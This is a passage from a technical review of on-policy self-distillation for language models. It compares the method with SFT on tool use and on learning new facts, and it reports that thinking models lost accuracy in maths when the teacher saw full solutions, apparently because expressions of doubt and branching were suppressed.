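The assumption has two parts, and Shenfeld and colleagues checked both with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a task that requires choosing the right call to a software tool. First, the teacher has to be good at the task. The model solved 42% of the examples without demonstrations and 100% with them. The demonstration contains the right call, which makes the 100% less impressive, but they also read 50 of the teacher's responses and found the reasoning valid in all of them. Second, the teacher has to stay close to the original model. Its KL divergence from that model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT on the same demonstrations.

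On tool use, science questions and medical questions, self-distillation taught the new task better than SFT and did little harm to other abilities. A model trained on the three tasks in turn kept its earlier skills with self-distillation but lost some of them with SFT. Pass@k rose at every $k$ up to 128, so the model hadn't just become more consistent. On tool use, training the student on text the same teacher had already written worked less well than having the student write the text itself, so the quality of the teacher doesn't explain the whole gain.

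The method could also teach facts. The researchers collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended, and generated questions about them. Some test questions were indirect, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year.

| Score in % | All details correct | Correct, with no false statements | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
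| Untrained model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9 | 37 | 7 |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 100 | 98 |
| Untrained model with the right article in its prompt | 91 | 100 | 100 |

Self-distillation scored almost as high as the model did with the article in front of it, which is about the most the teacher could pass on. The untrained model could not have answered any of these questions, so a model can learn from text it could not have written. However, the model only lacked the facts in the articles and could easily understand them, whereas it may not understand an olympiad proof. Further pretraining did much worse here than in the experiments by Xue and colleagues, who followed it with SFT on questions.

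This took about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times as long. The student also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text", although its prompt contained no such text. Leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss mostly removed these phrases.

### Thinking models that got worse

Shenfeld and colleagues trained one thinking model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on the medical task, using demonstrations that contained no reasoning. SFT lowered its score from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its answers by 29%, while self-distillation raised the score to 43.7% and shortened the answers by only 9%.

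Later experiments in mathematics had the opposite result. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five thinking models on 15,000 problems, with a full reference solution in the teacher's prompt. They tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, three contests of 30 problems each, and allowed nearly 39,000 tokens per answer.

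| Average score on three contests (%) | Before | After | 95% interval for the change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 30.8 | −9.5 to −3.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 53.4 | −8.8 to −2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 | −9.0 to −2.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 72.0 | 68.3 | −6.5 to −1.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 61.2 | 60.4 | −2.8 to +1.1 |

All five models got worse, by between 0.8 and 6.4 points. OLMo's drop is small enough to be due to chance, but the other four drops are not.

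On-policy distillation in general was not the cause. When Qwen3-8B taught Qwen3-1.7B with only the problem in its prompt, the student's score rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the same teacher also had the solution, the student's score fell from 37.2% to 35.0%. The gain without the solution might be chance, but the student scored 4.2 points lower when the teacher had the solution than when it didn't, which is well outside the margin of error.

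These comparisons also rule out the token limit alone as the reason the models learned to stop early. Kaur and colleagues cut off every training attempt at 4,096 tokens, but training with the ordinary teacher under the same limit left the student's answers about the same length.

The harm depended on how much the models could write. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better. With 32,000 or more, they mostly did worse. Training shortened the average answer from 19,400 tokens to 15,400. The teacher's answers also became much shorter, but this was safe because the teacher had the solution, whereas the student learned to write less without it.

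Giving the teacher only the final answer did less damage than giving it the full solution. That may help explain why Olmo improved on the medical task, where the demonstrations had no reasoning and the answers averaged fewer than 5,000 tokens even before training. In Kaur and colleagues' experiments, the OLMo model was also the least affected.

The results also depended on whether long reasoning was switched on during training. When Kaur and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with it off and tested the model with it on, the average score stayed at 59%. In a matching run with reasoning on in both training and testing, the average fell to 53.2%.

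Other evidence suggests that the solution contributes less to self-distillation than the method's design implies. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) compared teachers with and without the solution while holding everything else fixed. When reasoning was switched on for the teacher but not the student, the student improved whether or not the teacher had the solution. On new problems, students with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained 16 to 23 points from a teacher that had only the problem, and 6 to 11 from one that also had the solution. Most of what these students learned came from the teacher's longer reasoning. When the student reasoned too, a teacher without the solution was identical to the student and taught it nothing. Adding the solution then raised scores on the training problems by 3 to 7 points.

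### Branches and second thoughts

Kaur and colleagues looked for the damage at forks, the points where an attempt could go several ways. They count a position as a fork if no token has a probability of 25% or more. By Qwen3-4B's own probabilities, about 8.3% of positions in a typical rollout were forks. With the full solution in the prompt, only 3.5% were. The solution concentrates the model's probabilities on fewer continuations, so a student trained to imitate that model learns to try fewer alternatives.

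The effect is easiest to see in words that signal a change of mind. Suppose a student has made an error and writes "But wait". To a teacher without the solution, this is also a plausible continuation. A teacher with the solution predicts text that goes smoothly to the answer, so it gives "But wait" a low probability, and training discourages the student from writing it. In one wrong attempt that Kaur and colleagues examined, the two words scored −1.96 and −4.97. In an attempt that ended correctly, a "but" that began a correction scored −12.70, which means the teacher gave it a probability roughly 300,000 times lower than the student did.

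The students changed accordingly. Qwen3-1.7B wrote "wait" 3.85 times per 1,000 tokens before training, 3.79 times after learning from the ordinary larger teacher, and 2.54 times after learning from the same teacher when it was given the solution. The changes were smaller across the five self-distilled models, where words for checking fell by 17% relative to length and words for backtracking fell by 2%.

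This resembles the first view's point about recovery. In self-distillation, the student's training text does include its own mistakes, but the teacher's scores can make the student less likely to correct them. DAIL's invented justifications have a similar cause, since nothing prompts the teacher to question a result that is already in its context.

Two other papers link lost accuracy to lost expressions of doubt. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) finds that self-distillation can suppress these expressions in Qwen3, OLMo and distilled DeepSeek models. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tests the link more directly by running SFT on 800 of a model's own solutions written without expressions of doubt. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B fell from 50.0% to 30.0%, and three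 models not trained to reason at length lost 7 to 13 points. The missing doubt may not explain the whole drop, because the baseline is the models before SFT, and Chen and colleagues found that SFT on a model's stored answers can do harm even when they are unaltered.

Kaur and colleagues don't claim to have shown that fewer forks caused the lower scores. They do note that the developers of one self-distillation method now leave out the teacher's scores on words that express deliberation, because training was unstable with them included.

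Self-distillation seems less likely to harm instruction-tuned models than thinking models. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct's rollouts, forks made up about 6% of positions whether or not the solution was in the prompt. Kaur and colleagues report that self-distillation on Countdown puzzles helped instruction-tuned models more reliably than thinking models, but their figures support this only weakly. The two instruction-tuned models each gained 0.6 points on average, while one thinking model lost 1.1 points and the other gained 1.6. Of these four results, only the 1.6-point gain is hard to explain by chance. The stable fork rate and the run with reasoning switched off are stronger evidence for a difference.

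### Understanding a solution without being able to find it

All of these methods need a model that can use a solution it couldn't have found. That ability varies with model size. On science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues found that self-distillation did worse than SFT for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, but beat it by 4 points with 7 billion and by 7 points with 14 billion. They attribute this to larger models learning more from their prompts. In InT, too, corrections by the 30-billion-parameter model led to more successes than those by the 4-billion-parameter one.

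The model writing the corrections has to follow the prompt as well as be good at solving problems. When Yang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a model more specialised in reasoning, it sometimes stopped making the comparison and started solving the problem instead. Its corrections led to success on 73 of the 334 problems, compared with 80 for the instruction-tuned version, although more of the individual continuations were correct.

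For many hard problems, even the full solution was not enough. Yang and colleagues tried 4,048 problems, and for 1,076 of them, or about a quarter, the model wrote a correction that led to at least one correct answer in 32 continuations. Some of the other problems may have needed several corrections. On others, the model may not have followed the solution well enough to identify where its attempt went wrong.

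What a model learns from a solution may also help only on that problem. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reports that a teacher's derivation raised success from 12% to 59% on the problems it addressed, but not on neighbouring ones. POPE and InT did improve results on new contests, which suggests that models can also learn something more general, perhaps better habits of continuing and checking solutions. Neither set of experiments shows whether the model learned to use an expert's particular idea on other problems.

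Qu and colleagues expect their approach to reach its limit on problems that require knowledge the model lacks. They suggest that training for these problems may have to use targets derived from the expert solution after all, but leave open how to construct such targets without the model memorising them or RL becoming unstable.
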